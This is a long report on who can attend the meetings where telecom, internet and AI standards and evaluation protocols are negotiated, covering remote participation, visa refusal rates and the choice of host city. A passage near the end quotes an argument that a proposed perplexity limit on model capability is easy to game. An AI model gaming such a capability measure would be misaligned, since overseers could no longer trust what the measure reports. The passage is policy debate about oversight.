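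The completion of Release 17 counts against the strongest of the 2017 warnings, since the work covered far more than a drastically cut agenda. But 3GPP had agreed on the release's content in December 2019, at its last in-person plenaries before the pandemic, and the delegates already had working relationships built over years of travel. Release 17 is therefore good evidence that people who know each other can finish a plan online, but weaker evidence that strangers could have agreed on one. The groups were also growing as new industries took an interest in 5G, which would have slowed agreement in any format.

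### Returning to a venue

In October 2021 the partner organisations behind 3GPP endorsed five recommendations for going back (3GPP (2021)):

1. The plenary groups would meet in person first, all in one place.
2. Working groups would stay online until then, unless the leaders had a very good reason to make an exception.
3. Organisers would follow a common policy on infection risk.
4. The partners would monitor the policy and improve it with experience.
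5. The partners would coordinate the hosting of the first meetings.

A new committee met regularly to judge whether the next quarter's meetings could go ahead. In-person plenaries resumed in Budapest in June 2022. A radio working group met in Toulouse in August, where remote delegates could speak as well as listen, and all the working groups were due to meet there in November.

Barriers to entry returned when in-person meetings resumed. Morand and colleagues wrote that some regions still had quarantine, vaccination or testing rules, difficult visa applications and few flights, while others were easier to reach. All three meetings were in Europe, so delegates who faced quarantine on the way home probably had the most reason to stay away. The November meetings would be the first that quite a few delegates had attended in person.

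### Why Shenzhen was worse from home

Survey respondents who attended the IETF's Shenzhen meeting in person rated it 4.69 out of five, while remote respondents rated it 3.50. The gap was smaller in Montreal, where remote participants gave 4.10 and the overall rating was 4.48, which implies about 4.6 from people onsite. If Montreal's half-point gap is typical, the gap in Shenzhen was about 0.7 points wider than usual.

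Gohil and Mustafa attributed the drop to network disruptions that spoiled sound and video, poor remote support, agenda conflicts, and faults in Meetecho, the IETF's software for remote participants. Ratings for sound and video fell from 4.36 in Montreal to 3.55. Only 92 of the 730 remote participants answered the survey, and those who had trouble may have been more likely to respond.

Because of regulatory and security constraints, a local provider operated the meeting's network under the supervision of the IETF's engineers (IETF). The IETF has not said that this arrangement caused the disruptions. If the arrangement did cause them, the choice of host country affected even the people who avoided travelling there.

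Remote participants also miss much of what happens outside the official sessions. Side meetings, which participants arrange informally during the week, are becoming more popular. In Shenzhen, 15% of survey respondents went to more than five, compared with 5% in Montreal. Many side meetings overlapped with working group sessions, and people had trouble finding them on the agenda. Remote access to side meetings is improving, though, and respondents rated it 3.88, up from 3.12 in Vancouver in 2024.

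People who attend from home also have less time for the meeting. 3GPP's 2017 study warned that managers might expect remote delegates to carry on with their normal work, and BTW Media made the same point about the IETF's online meetings. An engineer who has travelled is plainly away on business, but one at home may have to answer routine messages during the session.

Better tools could remove some of these disadvantages. 3GPP's *A Feasibility Study on Virtual Presence in Physical Meetings* (2020) lists what a remote delegate would need in a hybrid meeting. A remote presenter must be able to hear the room and be heard, the chair must see a queue that includes remote speakers, and everybody must know the current status of each document. The presenter must also be able to join, and even lead, the work on revisions outside the session, which is harder to provide. The study leaves out remote chairing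 because chairs have so much to do.

### Time zones

An IETF session in Shenzhen began at 09:00, which was 02:00 in Berlin, 04:00 in Nairobi and 18:00 the previous evening in San Francisco. An engineer in Berlin whose employer forbade the trip could join remotely only by working through the night.

Distance often makes both travel and remote participation harder, because a long flight east or west also means a large time difference. But Nairobi is far to the south of Vienna and only one hour ahead in July, so a Kenyan without a visa could follow the 2026 Vienna meeting during a normal working day. Remote access therefore helps some excluded people much more than others.

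The IETF ran its online meetings in 2020 and 2021 on the local time of the city it had originally booked, starting around noon. Participants rated the Madrid hours in July 2020 at 3.86 and the Bangkok hours that November at 2.89. In July 2021 the IETF used San Francisco time, so the day began at about 21:00 in Berlin. Satisfaction with the policy fell (IETF), then recovered at the next meeting.

These scores mostly measure the comfort of North Americans and Europeans, who make up most of the IETF, so choosing hours by poll would tend to put meetings at night in Asia and Oceania. *Principles for Global Online Meetings* makes this objection to such polls, in which every option may be reasonable for one group and unreasonable for another. It notes that Australians usually end up awake past midnight and proposes rotating meeting times.

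Kühlewind and Duke proposed rotating any future online meetings among three six-hour daily slots, each of which falls at night in one of the IETF's three regions. An online meeting that follows an in-person one would use the slot that is worst for the region that just hosted. The table shows the proposed northern winter slots in local time.

| City | North America's night | Asia's night | Europe's night |
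|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 22:00–04:00 | 06:00–12:00 | 14:00–20:00 |
| Berlin | 07:00–13:00 | 15:00–21:00 | 23:00–05:00 |
| Shenzhen | 14:00–20:00 | 22:00–04:00 | 06:00–12:00 |
| Nairobi | 09:00–15:00 | 17:00–23:00 | 01:00–07:00 |
| São Paulo | 03:00–09:00 | 11:00–17:00 | 19:00–01:00 |
| Sydney | 17:00–23:00 | 01:00–07:00 | 09:00–15:00 |

In most of these cities, one meeting in three disrupts the night, but in São Paulo one starts very early and another ends after midnight. Kühlewind and Duke conceded that a scheme based on three regions would not treat everyone equally.

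Hybrid meetings cannot use this rotation, because the people onsite need to work during the day. Guidelines for one study group at the ITU, the United Nations' telecommunications agency, set meeting hours by the local working day (ITU, 2022). They also recommend that delegates presenting proposals attend in person whenever possible, because the group often reaches agreement by merging the best parts of competing proposals.

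*Reviewing Best Practices in Online Conferencing* (Ferlin, Hohlfeld and Bajpai, 2022) compared the IETF's approach with that of a research conference, which recorded its talks and held question sessions at several times of day. The authors could not say which was better. A conference can repeat a question session for people on another continent, but if a working group repeated a session where it made a decision, it might reach a different one.

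### One remote room in Tokyo

Three organisers offered to host remote rooms during the Shenzhen meeting, but the IETF approved only the Tokyo group, which had about 30 participants in three rooms. In a survey afterwards, 95% of respondents said they would probably or definitely join another remote gathering if something other than budget kept them from a meeting. They valued side conversations, dinners together and not having to present alone.

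They were less sure that the hub matched the in-person meeting. Of those who answered, 53% found it somewhat less productive than attending in person and 42% found it at least as productive (IETF LLC). These percentages are consistent with about 19 answers, so each person accounts for about five percentage points. It would be more useful to compare the hub with joining alone from home, since most of them would otherwise have done that.

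The rooms' microphones were not available, so speakers had to walk up to a web camera, and organisers sometimes adjusted the sound by hand. Security for outside guests made the hub much more expensive than the organisers had expected.

Other participants objected to the idea itself. They feared that the IETF would split into regional or like-minded groups, that only large companies could afford to run a hub, and that people would stop travelling if a chair or much of a working group joined from a hub. 3GPP's 2017 study had raised a similar concern that regional centres might encourage regional positions and make international compromise harder.

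The lack of requests for a room at the Vienna meeting is weak evidence of how much demand there is from excluded participants, because many regulars could easily reach Vienna and somebody has to organise and pay for a hub. The IETF LLC asked for comments by 27 September 2026 on whether to continue.

### Wider attendance, same influence?

BTW Media argued that online meetings widened access to the IETF but had not been shown to widen influence. Its evidence includes the July 2020 survey, in which 70% of respondents had been to at least six IETF meetings and 60% had authored an active draft. This evidence is suggestive but weak, because regulars are more likely to answer surveys. Two years is also a short test in an organisation where people build standing slowly.

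Some participants reply that the problem is how people run hybrid meetings, and much of the evidence supports them. When everybody was online, all speakers joined the same queue. When meetings returned to physical venues, remote participants again had to deal with the venue's local hours, side meetings that were hard to find, and unreliable sound. Some disadvantages come from the rules. For example, 3GPP lets only people in the room object at a face-to-face meeting, and it could change that without new technology.

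Better management would not solve the whole problem. During the fully online years, established participants could still phone each other, but newcomers often did not know whom to call. Morand and colleagues worried about delegates who had joined 3GPP during the pandemic and knew the other delegates only from emails and conference calls. Remote participation probably works best for people like Ranjbar, who already had an office and contacts when the US travel ban kept him at home.

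The option to join remotely can also make it harder for newcomers to travel. Ferlin and colleagues, writing about research conferences, noted that employers and funders may see no reason to pay for a trip when online attendance is possible, and that people new to a field have the most trouble justifying the expense. An engineer in Nairobi could then lose the one visit that would have introduced them to the people they need to persuade.

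## Where AI safety standards and evaluation protocols are negotiated, and who can attend

Governments, companies and researchers negotiate how to manage and test AI systems in at least six international forums. Some of these have membership rules that exclude people from non-member countries even if they have a visa for the host country. The European committee that writes standards for the EU's AI Act takes delegations from European national bodies. A network of nine countries and the EU agrees on guidance for testing AI models, and it has no published way to apply for membership.

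The table describes each forum as of December 2026.

| Forum | What it produces | Who may take part | Recent meeting places | Remote attendance | Known access problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 | International AI standards | National bodies, their experts, and liaison organisations | Seoul, Versailles, New Delhi, Sydney, Singapore | Yes, about half of delegates | None in its public reports |
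| CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 | European standards for the AI Act | European national bodies and their experts | European host cities | Yes; groups do much of their drafting online | Other countries' national bodies have no vote |
| Institutes' network (NAAIMES) | Guidance on evaluating AI models | Ten members, plus invited guests | San Francisco, San Diego, New Delhi (planned), Seoul | Unclear | No published way to apply |
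| AI summits | Political declarations | Whoever the host invites | Bletchley Park, Seoul, Paris, New Delhi | Occasional; leaders met online for Seoul | New Delhi's dates fell on the Lunar New Year |
| UN dialogue and scientific panel | Discussion among governments; a yearly scientific report | All member states; 40 appointed experts | Geneva, with New York to follow in 2027 | Unclear | US visa rules apply in New York |
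| IETF groups on AI | Internet protocols and formats | Anyone | Madrid, Montreal, Shenzhen, Vienna, San Francisco | Yes | Visas, employers' travel rules and cost |

### The ISO and IEC committee

ISO and the IEC write AI standards together in SC 42, a subcommittee of their joint committee on information technology, JTC 1. Its best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, sets out how an organisation should manage the AI it builds or uses, and auditors can certify companies against it. The subcommittee's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025) reports 40 published documents and 61 active projects, including a series on testing AI systems.

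Experts need a nomination to take part, either from a national body or from an outside organisation with liaison status. Liaison organisations can contribute but not vote. ISO lists 29 of them, including the OECD, Consumers International and the Partnership on AI. Ten are European institutions or associations, such as the European Commission and the European Trade Union Confederation. The list includes no equivalent bodies from Africa, Asia or Latin America.

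SC 42's membership has grown quickly, but attendance at its plenaries has not. Diab (2023), in *SC 42 Summary of Plenary Outcomes*, counted 60 member countries and about 250 delegates at the October 2023 plenary in Vienna, with about 67% of delegates attending in person. Two years later the committee had 75 members, 49 of them P-members, and still reported about 250 delegates at a typical plenary, half of them remote. In-person attendance fell from roughly 170 to 125, and total delegates per member country fell from 4.2 to 3.3. These are the committee's own rounded figures, but the decline is clear enough.

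Developing countries made up a third of the members in both years but hold far fewer of the leadership posts. Of the 19 posts in the 2025 business plan, the United States and Ireland have four each, Japan three and the United Kingdom two. China and South Africa have one each, and India has none. China's convenor leads the working group whose projects include measuring how well AI systems perform tasks, and two British convenors lead the joint group on testing.

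It is harder to establish how many countries attend, because hosts count differently. Construction World's *India Hosts ISO-IEC Meet, Pushes for Global AI Standards Leadership* reported more than 350 experts from 70 countries at the 2025 plenary in New Delhi. Standards Australia (2025) expected more than 180 experts in Sydney that October. For Singapore in April 2026, Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026) expected over 250 experts from more than 35 national bodies. Seventy countries is nearly the whole membership and 35 is less than half of it, so the Indian figure may count the committee's members rather than the countries that attended. If New Delhi drew 100 more people than usual, many were probably local. Without a breakdown by country, nobody can work out how the host region affects attendance at SC 42 meetings.

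Attendance at the parent committee's plenaries hints that location affects who comes. *China Hosted Second Plenary Meeting of ISO/IEC JTC1 in 2025*, by SESEC (a European project that follows standardisation in China), reported more than 100 delegates in Chengdu, 29 of them in the Chinese delegation, so the host supplied up to 29% of attendees. ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2026) appears to list 25 P-members, including China, India, Nigeria and South Africa, as present at the next plenary, in São Paulo in May 2026. The only observer country on the list is Peru, which borders Brazil. Its attendance is what one would expect if a shorter trip helps, but one country proves little.

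A plenary may also matter less than the number of delegates suggests. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024) lists 34 resolutions passed at Versailles, all unanimously unless otherwise noted. Many of them approve projects or set up groups. Most arguments over wording take place in the working groups, so a count of plenary delegates is a poor guide to who influences the text. SC 42 reports more than 800 experts in all, over three times the attendance of a plenary.

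### Where SC 42 meets

SC 42 has held 11 in-person plenaries, from Beijing in 2018 to Singapore in April 2026. Five were in Asia, four in Europe, one in California and one in Australia. None was in Africa or Latin America, although a third of the members are developing countries. The United States supplies the chair and the secretariat, but the committee has not met there since its second plenary, in Sunnyvale, so US entry rules have not affected its recent meetings.

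In the spring of 2021, the committee had confirmed hosts in St Petersburg, Salerno, Sydney, Tel Aviv and Vienna (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2024). The pandemic moved the first three meetings online, and in April 2023 the committee met in Berlin instead of Tel Aviv. The only reason it gave was that it had rechecked its pre-pandemic commitments. Tel Aviv would have been difficult for delegates from countries that do not recognise Israel, and St Petersburg would have been difficult for many Europeans if the meeting had been a year later.

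No visa refusals appear in SC 42's public reports. When the committee listed its difficulties in 2025, it named overlapping meetings, call fatigue and the need for more kinds of stakeholder, and it sent national bodies a survey about their problems. The lack of reported refusals is weak evidence that visas cause no trouble, because a national body whose one delegate is kept from travelling by a visa delay may simply join online, as half the delegates already do.

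Singapore proposed a new standard for testing generative AI systems, ISO/IEC 42119-8, and the committee was due to discuss it at the meeting Singapore hosted. The proposal covers benchmarking, which scores a system on a fixed set of tasks, and red teaming, in which testers try to make the system misbehave. According to MLex, it builds on Singapore's testing toolkit and trials. If the committee adopts the proposal, that earlier work may be as good an explanation as the meeting's location.

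MLex reported that officials at the plenary called for more participation from emerging economies. The previous week, ANSI, the American national standards body, had run a training course in the same city for people from East Asia and the Pacific. ANSI's *Broad-Based Foundational Training Workshop on International AI Standardization* (2026) lists speakers from the US embassy and the State Department. The course ended on a Friday and the plenary began the following Monday, so one air fare could have covered both, though it is unclear whether anyone stayed on.

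### The European committee for the AI Act

CEN and CENELEC are the European counterparts of ISO and the IEC. Their joint committee, JTC 21, writes the standards that the European Commission requested in support of the AI Act. Once the Commission accepts a standard and publishes its reference, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. JTC 21's wording is therefore more closely tied to the law than most wording in SC 42. The EU has postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), so the negotiators have more time than they expected.

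The national bodies of 34 European countries send the delegations and cast the votes. A few of these countries, such as the United Kingdom, Norway and Türkiye, are outside the EU. None of these bodies could nominate an engineer from a company in Nairobi or Bengaluru, and moving the meeting to either city would not change that.

Large foreign companies can get round the membership rule because staff at a European subsidiary can join the national committee of the country where they work. Foreign firms' subsidiaries joined 3GPP through its Indian partner in much the same way. The rule therefore restricts small companies, universities and public bodies outside Europe most, because they have no office there.

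Those organisations can reach JTC 21 indirectly, through SC 42. Under the Vienna Agreement, ISO and CEN can develop a standard together and vote on it in parallel, and the Frankfurt Agreement lets the IEC and CENELEC do the same. SC 42 appointed a representative to JTC 21 in 2021 and has since set up a group to support the cooperation. The two committees planned a joint ballot on a specification for safety functions that use AI, and a Kenyan or Indian comment on that text would count.

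It is unclear how often this works. SC 42 listed the use of the two agreements among its challenges in 2024, and a year later it reported that collaboration and discussions were continuing. The United States Studies Centre pointed to the complexity of adopting ISO/IEC 42001 in Europe while the EU implements its own AI Act. When JTC 21 decides that an international text does not fit the Act and writes its own, countries outside Europe have no vote on the new text.

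There seems to be no public count of who attends JTC 21's plenaries, by country or by sector.

### The institutes' network

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced the new name and the United Kingdom's appointment as coordinator after a meeting in San Diego.

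The network has had the same ten members since its first meeting, in San Francisco in November 2024, but they differ slightly from the governments that signed its statement of intent in Seoul that May. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) listed ten countries and the EU as signatories. Germany and Italy signed, but CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) did not count them among the initial members. They presumably still have some influence through the EU. Kenya became a member without having signed. The network's announcements do not explain these changes or state what a country must do to join.

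Membership in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes does not seem to require a finished institute. European Office of Cyprus' *First meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* described the participants in San Francisco as institutes and "government-mandated offices". Takshashila Institution's *State of AI Governance, 2025* (2026) reported that India was still working to establish an institute. The network planned to meet at India's AI summit in February 2026, according to *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* by UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute. An official in New Delhi would have needed neither a visa nor a flight to reach that meeting, but India was not a member, and it was still not on the membership list in July.

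China's absence is more clearly political. IAPS, a research institute that works on AI policy, expected in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* that the United States and its allies might be reluctant to include the Chinese government. It also outlined a possible structure with a few permanent seats, probably for the British and American institutes, and one to three rotating seats for other core members. Affiliates and observers would comment. An affiliate or observer tier would let India or Nigeria take part without the founders having to agree on full membership, but the network has not announced one.

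In July 2026 the members met in Seoul alongside a large machine-learning conference, and the network completed its first guidance. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) mentions guests from industry and civil society but doesn't name them or say how many attended. The announcements from the San Diego meeting give no more detail. That meeting also coincided with a machine-learning conference, which makes the trip cheaper only for researchers who were already going.

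### What the ten members agreed

The guidance, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), is for independent evaluators who run existing tests and have software grade the answers. It takes them through the work in order:

1. Decide why the evaluation is necessary and define exactly what it should measure.
2. Choose tests that measure this, are neither too easy nor too hard, and are unlikely to have been in the model's training data.
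3. Write the evaluation protocol, which fixes the test items, the wording of the prompts, the way of querying the model and the scoring.
4. Try to bring out the model's real ability, a step known as capability elicitation, and record each change.
5. Run the tests, keep track of the results and look for errors.

In the third and fourth steps, an evaluator can either give every model the same prompt or look for the prompt that suits each model best, and this choice can change which model looks more capable. Suppose model A scores 60% and model B 50% with a common prompt, but A scores 65% and B 75% when each has its own best prompt. NAAIMES recommends identical scoring in all cases but lets the treatment of prompts depend on the purpose of the evaluation. A company whose model responds badly to standard prompts would have good reason to want a representative present when the members agreed on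 that wording.

The network's text also shows how an early draft can matter more than a venue. NAAIMES names NIST AI 800-2 as the most notable document it builds on, and takes from it the three design principles of comparability, resemblance to real use, and control of costs. The American institute that drafted NIST AI 800-2 also hosted the San Diego meeting. NIST (2026), the institute's parent agency, wrote that the consensus there reflected many of the institute's efforts, and that the institute would continue to advocate for US interests. The draft alone could explain that influence, since other members would have had to start from it in any city.

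In the February statement, the members agreed that evaluators should consider how a system performs in different languages and cultures, because its safeguards may work in one and fail in another. This is the statement's most relevant point for the countries left out. Kenya is the only African member, and neither China nor India had a seat. Evaluators in countries without a seat can apply the guidance and write to its authors, but they cannot help decide how much testing in Hindi or Hausa is enough.

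### Summits and the United Nations

The AI summits began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023 and continued in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. Their declarations are not binding and contain no test procedures, but the institutes' network grew out of the Seoul summit. The host decides whom to invite, so access has varied with the host's politics. Britain invited China to Bletchley Park, and China signed the declaration, as did India, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda. A summit's date can discourage attendance, as visa rules can. India held its summit in the third week of February 2026, the week of the Lunar New Year, when many people in China are on holiday.

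The United Nations has the widest membership of the six forums. In August 2025 its General Assembly created a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, open to all member states, and a scientific panel of 40 experts, who serve as individuals and summarise the evidence each year. Neither writes standards. The Assembly chose to hold the first dialogue in Geneva in July 2026, alongside the large annual AI for Good event, and the next in New York.

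Attendance at AI for Good suggests who is likely to come to a meeting that excludes almost nobody. ITU's *AI for Good* (2026) reported participants from more than 169 countries in 2025, of whom 79% were from developed countries and 21% from developing ones, where most of the world's population lives. Government delegations to the dialogue may be more balanced, because each state can send somebody from its mission in Geneva, but researchers and civil society groups still have to pay fares and apply for visas.

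### AI at the IETF

The IETF's work on AI concerns how AI systems use the internet rather than whether they are safe. Its AI Preferences working group, set up in 2025, is developing a common way for publishers to state whether AI developers may use their content. In May 2026 the Internet Architecture Board published a report on a workshop about "AI control", here meaning a website's control over the programs that collect its pages for AI companies. The many sessions on AI agents at the Shenzhen and Vienna meetings dealt mainly with how agents find and communicate with each other.

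The IETF publishes far more about its participants than the other forums do. Registrations for its Vienna meeting came from 77 countries or economies. In its 2025 community survey, 53% of respondents came from industry, 22% from academia, 9% from civil society and 8% from government. SC 42 reports the total number of delegates but not their sectors, and the institutes' network reports neither.

### Where China, India and African countries stand

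| Forum | China | India | African countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| SC 42 | Member; one convenor; hosted in 2018 | Member; no convenor; hosted in 2025 | South Africa has one joint convenor |
| JTC 21 | Not a member | Not a member | None is a member |
| Institutes' network | Not a member | Not a member | Kenya only |
| AI summits | Signed at Bletchley Park | Signed at Bletchley Park; hosted in 2026 | Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda signed at Bletchley Park |
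| UN dialogue | Member state | Member state | All are member states |
| IETF | Open to individuals; hosted in 2026 | Open to individuals | Open to individuals |

China is a full member of SC 42, the committee that writes international AI standards, but is not a member of the network that writes guidance for evaluators. It can also prepare at home on a scale that few countries match. SESEC's *SAC/SC42(Artificial Intelligence) Second Standards Week in December 2025* reported more than 400 participants at a meeting of China's AI standards committee, more than SC 42 reports at its plenaries. A missing visa matters less to a delegation when hundreds of colleagues have already agreed on its position and half the international meeting is online.

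India is unusual in having hosted both SC 42 and the summit series without holding any of SC 42's leadership posts or a seat in the network. So far, hosting has brought it visitors and publicity. Staffing is an earlier obstacle for most African countries. SC 42 is open to any country whose national body joins, but a national body that already struggles to staff the committees on food and water may have nobody to spare for AI.

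### Protocols written outside the forums

Many of the procedures that evaluators use come from single organisations. The first guidance from NAAIMES omits several kinds of evaluation, including red teaming, tests of AI agents on long tasks, and tests of how likely a model is to behave in a particular way. For AI agents, it refers readers to NIST and to an example protocol from METR, a non-profit evaluator in California. For studies of whether a model helps people do something dangerous, it refers them to suggestions from RAND, an American research organisation. The network plans to take up AI agents next, so these texts will probably be its starting point.

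Nobody needs a visa to read or influence a document of this kind. However, its authors are free to ignore comments, whereas an ISO committee must at least reply to those from national bodies. NIST is more open than most because it published its draft for public comment, which lets an evaluator in Lagos respond on the same terms as one in Boston.

AI companies also coordinate among themselves. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of leading developers, described how its members can use outside assessors. It argued that the best way to use them depends on how close a model is to a dangerous capability, the risks involved and the expertise a company already has. It wants evaluation methods and best practice to advance "in parallel to longer-term standards". If they do, much will be settled before a standards committee meets.

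A protocol developed outside a standards committee can enter a formal standard by reference. MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks and has liaison status with SC 42, attended the Sydney plenary and reported that two standards in the committee's testing series now refer to its benchmarks. Delegates in Sydney could debate whether to cite a benchmark whose questions MLCommons had already chosen.

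The exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic in late 2026 went further, because it concerned a measure that could decide how capable an AI system is allowed to be. On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree to limit how far their systems exceed human ability, and raise the limits only after demonstrating adequate safeguards. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), the suggested metric was perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text.

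A model reads a text in small pieces called tokens and assigns a probability to each possible next one. If the text has *N* tokens and the model gave the token that actually came next a probability of *pᵢ* each time, then:

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) × Σ ln *pᵢ*)

A model that always gives the right token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. A lower perplexity is better.

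Anthropic responded publicly four days later with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). In it, Jared Kaplan gave Anthropic's own figures on the measure and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also warned that it would push companies towards reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trying tasks and receiving rewards. This training can make a model much better at a job without making it better at predicting text, so a limit on perplexity might miss the improvement.

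An agreed limit would also need a detailed protocol. Suppose one model splits a passage into 250 tokens and has a perplexity of 4, while another splits it into 200 tokens and has a perplexity of about 5.7. Both give the passage the same probability (4⁻²⁵⁰ and 5.657⁻²⁰⁰ are both 2⁻⁵⁰⁰), but the second appears worse. Negotiators would have to agree on a common unit, such as the character. They would also have to choose the text, because a model that predicts English very well may predict Swahili poorly.

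The proposal and the reply did not require a meeting, and anyone could read both. Anthropic could test OpenAI's idea within days because it had strong unreleased models to measure. A government or university without such models could object on principle, as Kaplan partly did, but it could not offer comparable figures, and a visa or remote access would not have changed that.

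## Choosing places and formats for AI standards meetings

A better venue helps only where people who can enter the host country can also take part in the drafting. They can in SC 42, the ISO and IEC committee on AI, and in the IETF's groups on AI. A Nigerian evaluator with a valid visa would still have no seat on the European committee JTC 21 or in the institutes' network.

| Forum | What mostly decides who takes part | Change most likely to help |
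|---|---|---|
| SC 42 | Whether a national body can spare and send an expert | Travel money and hosts that are easy to enter |
| IETF groups on AI | Visas, employers and cost | Hosts that are easy to enter; better remote access |
| UN dialogue | Which officials and experts can enter the host city | A host that honours its promises on entry |
| JTC 21 | European membership | More joint drafting with SC 42 |
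| Institutes' network | Agreement among ten members | Observer seats and published drafts |
| AI summits | The host's guest list | Published rules on invitations |

### Four host cities for twenty delegates

Suppose a committee has 20 member countries, and each sends one delegate who travels on that country's passport and holds no visa yet. Ten of the countries are Australia, Brazil, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The other ten are Bangladesh, China, India, Iran, Kenya, Nigeria, Pakistan, Saudi Arabia, Senegal and South Africa. The committee can meet in San Francisco, Geneva, Singapore or Kuala Lumpur.

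The United States restricts entry for nationals of 39 countries. An August 2026 court ruling left these restrictions in place and struck down only a separate pause on immigrant visas, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *A Guide to Trump's Travel Ban and Visa Pause, by Country*. Iran is under a full ban. The White House's *Fact Sheet President Donald J. Trump Further Restricts and Limits the Entry* (2025) lists Nigeria and Senegal under partial restrictions. These suspend the business-visitor visa that a delegate would use, according to Best Law Firms' *Trump Administration Expands Travel Ban to 36 Countries*, though its headline gives a lower count.

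The next table shows how often consulates refuse the 11 nationalities that need a visa for at least one of the four cities.

| Nationality | San Francisco | Geneva | Singapore | Kuala Lumpur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh | 61% | 55% | Visa needed | Visa needed |
| Brazil | 15% | No visa | No visa | No visa |
| China | 20% | 5% | No visa | No visa |
| India | 22% | 15% | Visa needed | No visa |
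| Iran | Barred | 26% | Visa needed | No visa |
| Kenya | 68% | 29% | No visa | No visa |
| Nigeria | Barred | 46% | Visa needed | Visa needed |
| Pakistan | 52% | 47% | Visa needed | Visa needed |
| Saudi Arabia | 6% | 6% | No visa | No visa |
| Senegal | Barred | 47% | No visa | No visa |
| South Africa | 12% | 6% | No visa | No visa |

The American refusal rates are for visitor visas in the 2025 fiscal year and come from the US State Department's *Adjusted Refusal Rate*. A visitor to Geneva needs a Schengen visa, which covers 29 European countries, so the Geneva column uses Schengen refusal rates for 2024. The rates for Bangladesh, Iran, Nigeria and Senegal come from the European Commission's *Visa applications reach 11.7 million* (2025), and those for Kenya and South Africa from The Outlier, a South African data-journalism site. The other four come from *Schengen visa rejection rates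 2025* (2026), a compilation of Commission data by the insurance seller HelloSafe. Singapore and Malaysia do not appear to publish refusal rates by nationality.

The expected number of delegates lost in each city is the sum of its refusal rates, with each barred delegate counted as one. The Singapore and Kuala Lumpur figures use the Schengen rates. Fares are the same round prices as in the earlier comparison of home cities, $400 within a continent and $1,200 between continents.

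| | San Francisco | Geneva | Singapore | Kuala Lumpur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delegates who need a visa or are barred | 11 | 10 | 5 | 3 |
| Expected absences | 5.6 | 2.8 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| Fares, one delegate per country | $22,400 | $21,600 | $16,400 | $16,800 |
| Fares, larger Western delegations | $40,000 | $36,000 | $40,400 | $40,800 |

If every country sends one delegate, San Francisco ranks last on both visas and fares. The borrowed refusal rates have little effect on the ranking, because Singapore would lose only 2.6 delegates even if it refused visas as often as the United States does. Three delegates would need visas for Kuala Lumpur, rising to four if Malaysia let its temporary waiver for Indians lapse at the end of 2026.

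Real delegations differ in size, so in the last row the United States, Canada, Britain, France and Germany send five people each, for 40 delegates in all. Geneva becomes the cheapest city to reach. Expected absences do not change, because none of the 20 extra people needs a visa for any of the four cities.

Weighing travel costs against absences requires putting a dollar value on preventing one absence. If delegations are equal in size, Singapore ranks first when that value is below about $1,000, and Kuala Lumpur ranks first above that. If the Western delegations are larger, Geneva ranks first up to about $3,600, and Kuala Lumpur above that. On the same assumptions, a fare and a week's hotel for one intercontinental delegate cost $2,700. A committee that would pay at most that much to prevent an absence should therefore choose Kuala Lumpur if delegations are equal and Geneva if the Western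 ones are larger.

Employers' travel rules could change this order, but companies rarely publish them. If one employer barred one delegate from going to Singapore, Singapore would tie with Geneva. Geneva would fall to San Francisco's level if three delegates were barred from going there. The figures also don't cover a host country's laws. When the IETF asked its participants about possible venues in 2023, Malaysia and China worried them most, and the IETF kept both in its pool.

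Refusal rates cover all applicants, most of whom are not delegates with an employer, a return ticket and an invitation. They can be very misleading for nationalities that seldom need a visa. The American refusal rate for Canadians is 53% because only Canadians with unusual cases apply. The choice of city within Europe may also matter. Slovenia did not issue a visa to 46.1% of its Indian applicants in 2025, according to Business Today's *Schengen nations with worst approval rates in 2025* (2026), while HelloSafe's figure for the Swiss consulate in New Delhi a year earlier was 12.0%. The two countries may attract different applicants, but an organiser who expects Indian delegates has some reason to prefer Geneva to Ljubljana.

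### Rotation weighted by visa burden

The IETF rotates its meetings by continent and 3GPP by country, and neither rule accounts for which delegates can enter the host country. At the rates above, if the committee met once each in San Francisco, Geneva and Singapore, a Japanese delegate could attend all three meetings and a Senegalese delegate could attend about 1.5 on average. Replacing San Francisco with Kuala Lumpur would raise the Senegalese delegate's average to 2.5.

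A committee could weight its rotation by visa burden as follows:

1. After each meeting, add the host's refusal rate for each member country to a running total for that country, counting a ban as 100%.
2. Collect offers from possible hosts.
3. Choose the city that adds least to the totals of the countries that already have the highest ones.

The second step is the weak point because hosts usually volunteer, and a committee with only one offer has no choice to make. The scheme would work as a tie-breaker between offers, or with a budget for meeting in places where nobody has offered to host. It would also disadvantage some people who are not counted in the totals, such as foreign engineers in California who fear trouble at the border when they return to the United States.

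Whether a location passes a test of visa access depends mainly on whose attendance organisers count. Under the IETF's process in 2023, a host's entry restrictions disqualified it only if they were likely to affect more than 20% of potential onsite participants. The IETF estimated that share from past onsite attendance, which included few of the people whom visa rules had always kept away. With equal delegations, San Francisco would lose 28% of delegates and fail such a test. With the larger Western delegations, it would lose 14% and pass, although the same delegates would be missing.

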